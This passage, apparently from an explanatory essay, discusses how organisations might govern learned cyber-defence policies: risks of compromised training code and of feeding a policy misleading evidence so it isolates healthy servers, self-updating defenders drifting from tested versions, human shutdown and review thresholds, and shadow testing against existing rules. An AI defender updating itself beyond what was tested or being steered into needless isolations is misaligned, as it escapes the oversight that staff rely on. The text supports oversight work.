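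The last row matters more as a policy gains authority, because an attacker gains much less from compromising a policy that can only advise. Vyas and colleagues warn that an insider or a compromised supplier could alter the training code, and that an attacker who controlled the defender might eventually control the network. An intruder could also feed a policy misleading evidence until it isolates a healthy server.

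A defender needs updates to keep up with new attacks, but if it updates itself every night, it is no longer the policy that passed the tests. An organisation could let a copy learn and test that copy again before it replaces the working version.

Lohn and colleagues' interviewees also said staff must be able to see what the defender is doing, redirect it or shut it down, and later review a record of its decisions and reasons. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) make similar proposals in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, including explicit thresholds at which a person must step in. A threshold might be the third isolation within an hour, or any action on a server. Such rules are easy to state and check, but organisations would still have to set the numbers by testing on their own networks.

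### Rules that already act without asking

Many organisations already let software act on its own. Morley (2026), of the security company NullRabbit Labs, describes two arrangements. In one, customers accept a vendor's accuracy claims without evidence from their own network. In the other, people approve types of response in advance. In Morley's view, both work for known threats but fail when an attack does not fit a predefined category.

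Under the second arrangement, a rule might isolate any laptop on which a known ransomware program starts. Staff can read the rule, list the machines it could affect and change it quickly. Nobody can read a neural network's weights in that way, so staff have to rely much more on tests when deciding what a learned policy may do.

Readable rules can still be bad. On Crate, the policy trained with noise outperformed the simple rule, and Frazer-Nash reports that ARCD's learned defenders outperformed rules written by human experts in its test environments. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand 13,100 clean tests of a learned policy but let a rule with no such record isolate the same laptops.

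A fairer comparison would run the policy and the existing rule on the same live alerts for several weeks, with the policy's commands switched off. It would then test both against the same attacks on an emulated copy. If the policy stopped at least as many attacks and proposed fewer needless isolations, there would be a good case for giving it the rule's permissions on those laptops. Permission to restore a server would need a separate test that compares the policy with a rule or person already doing that job.
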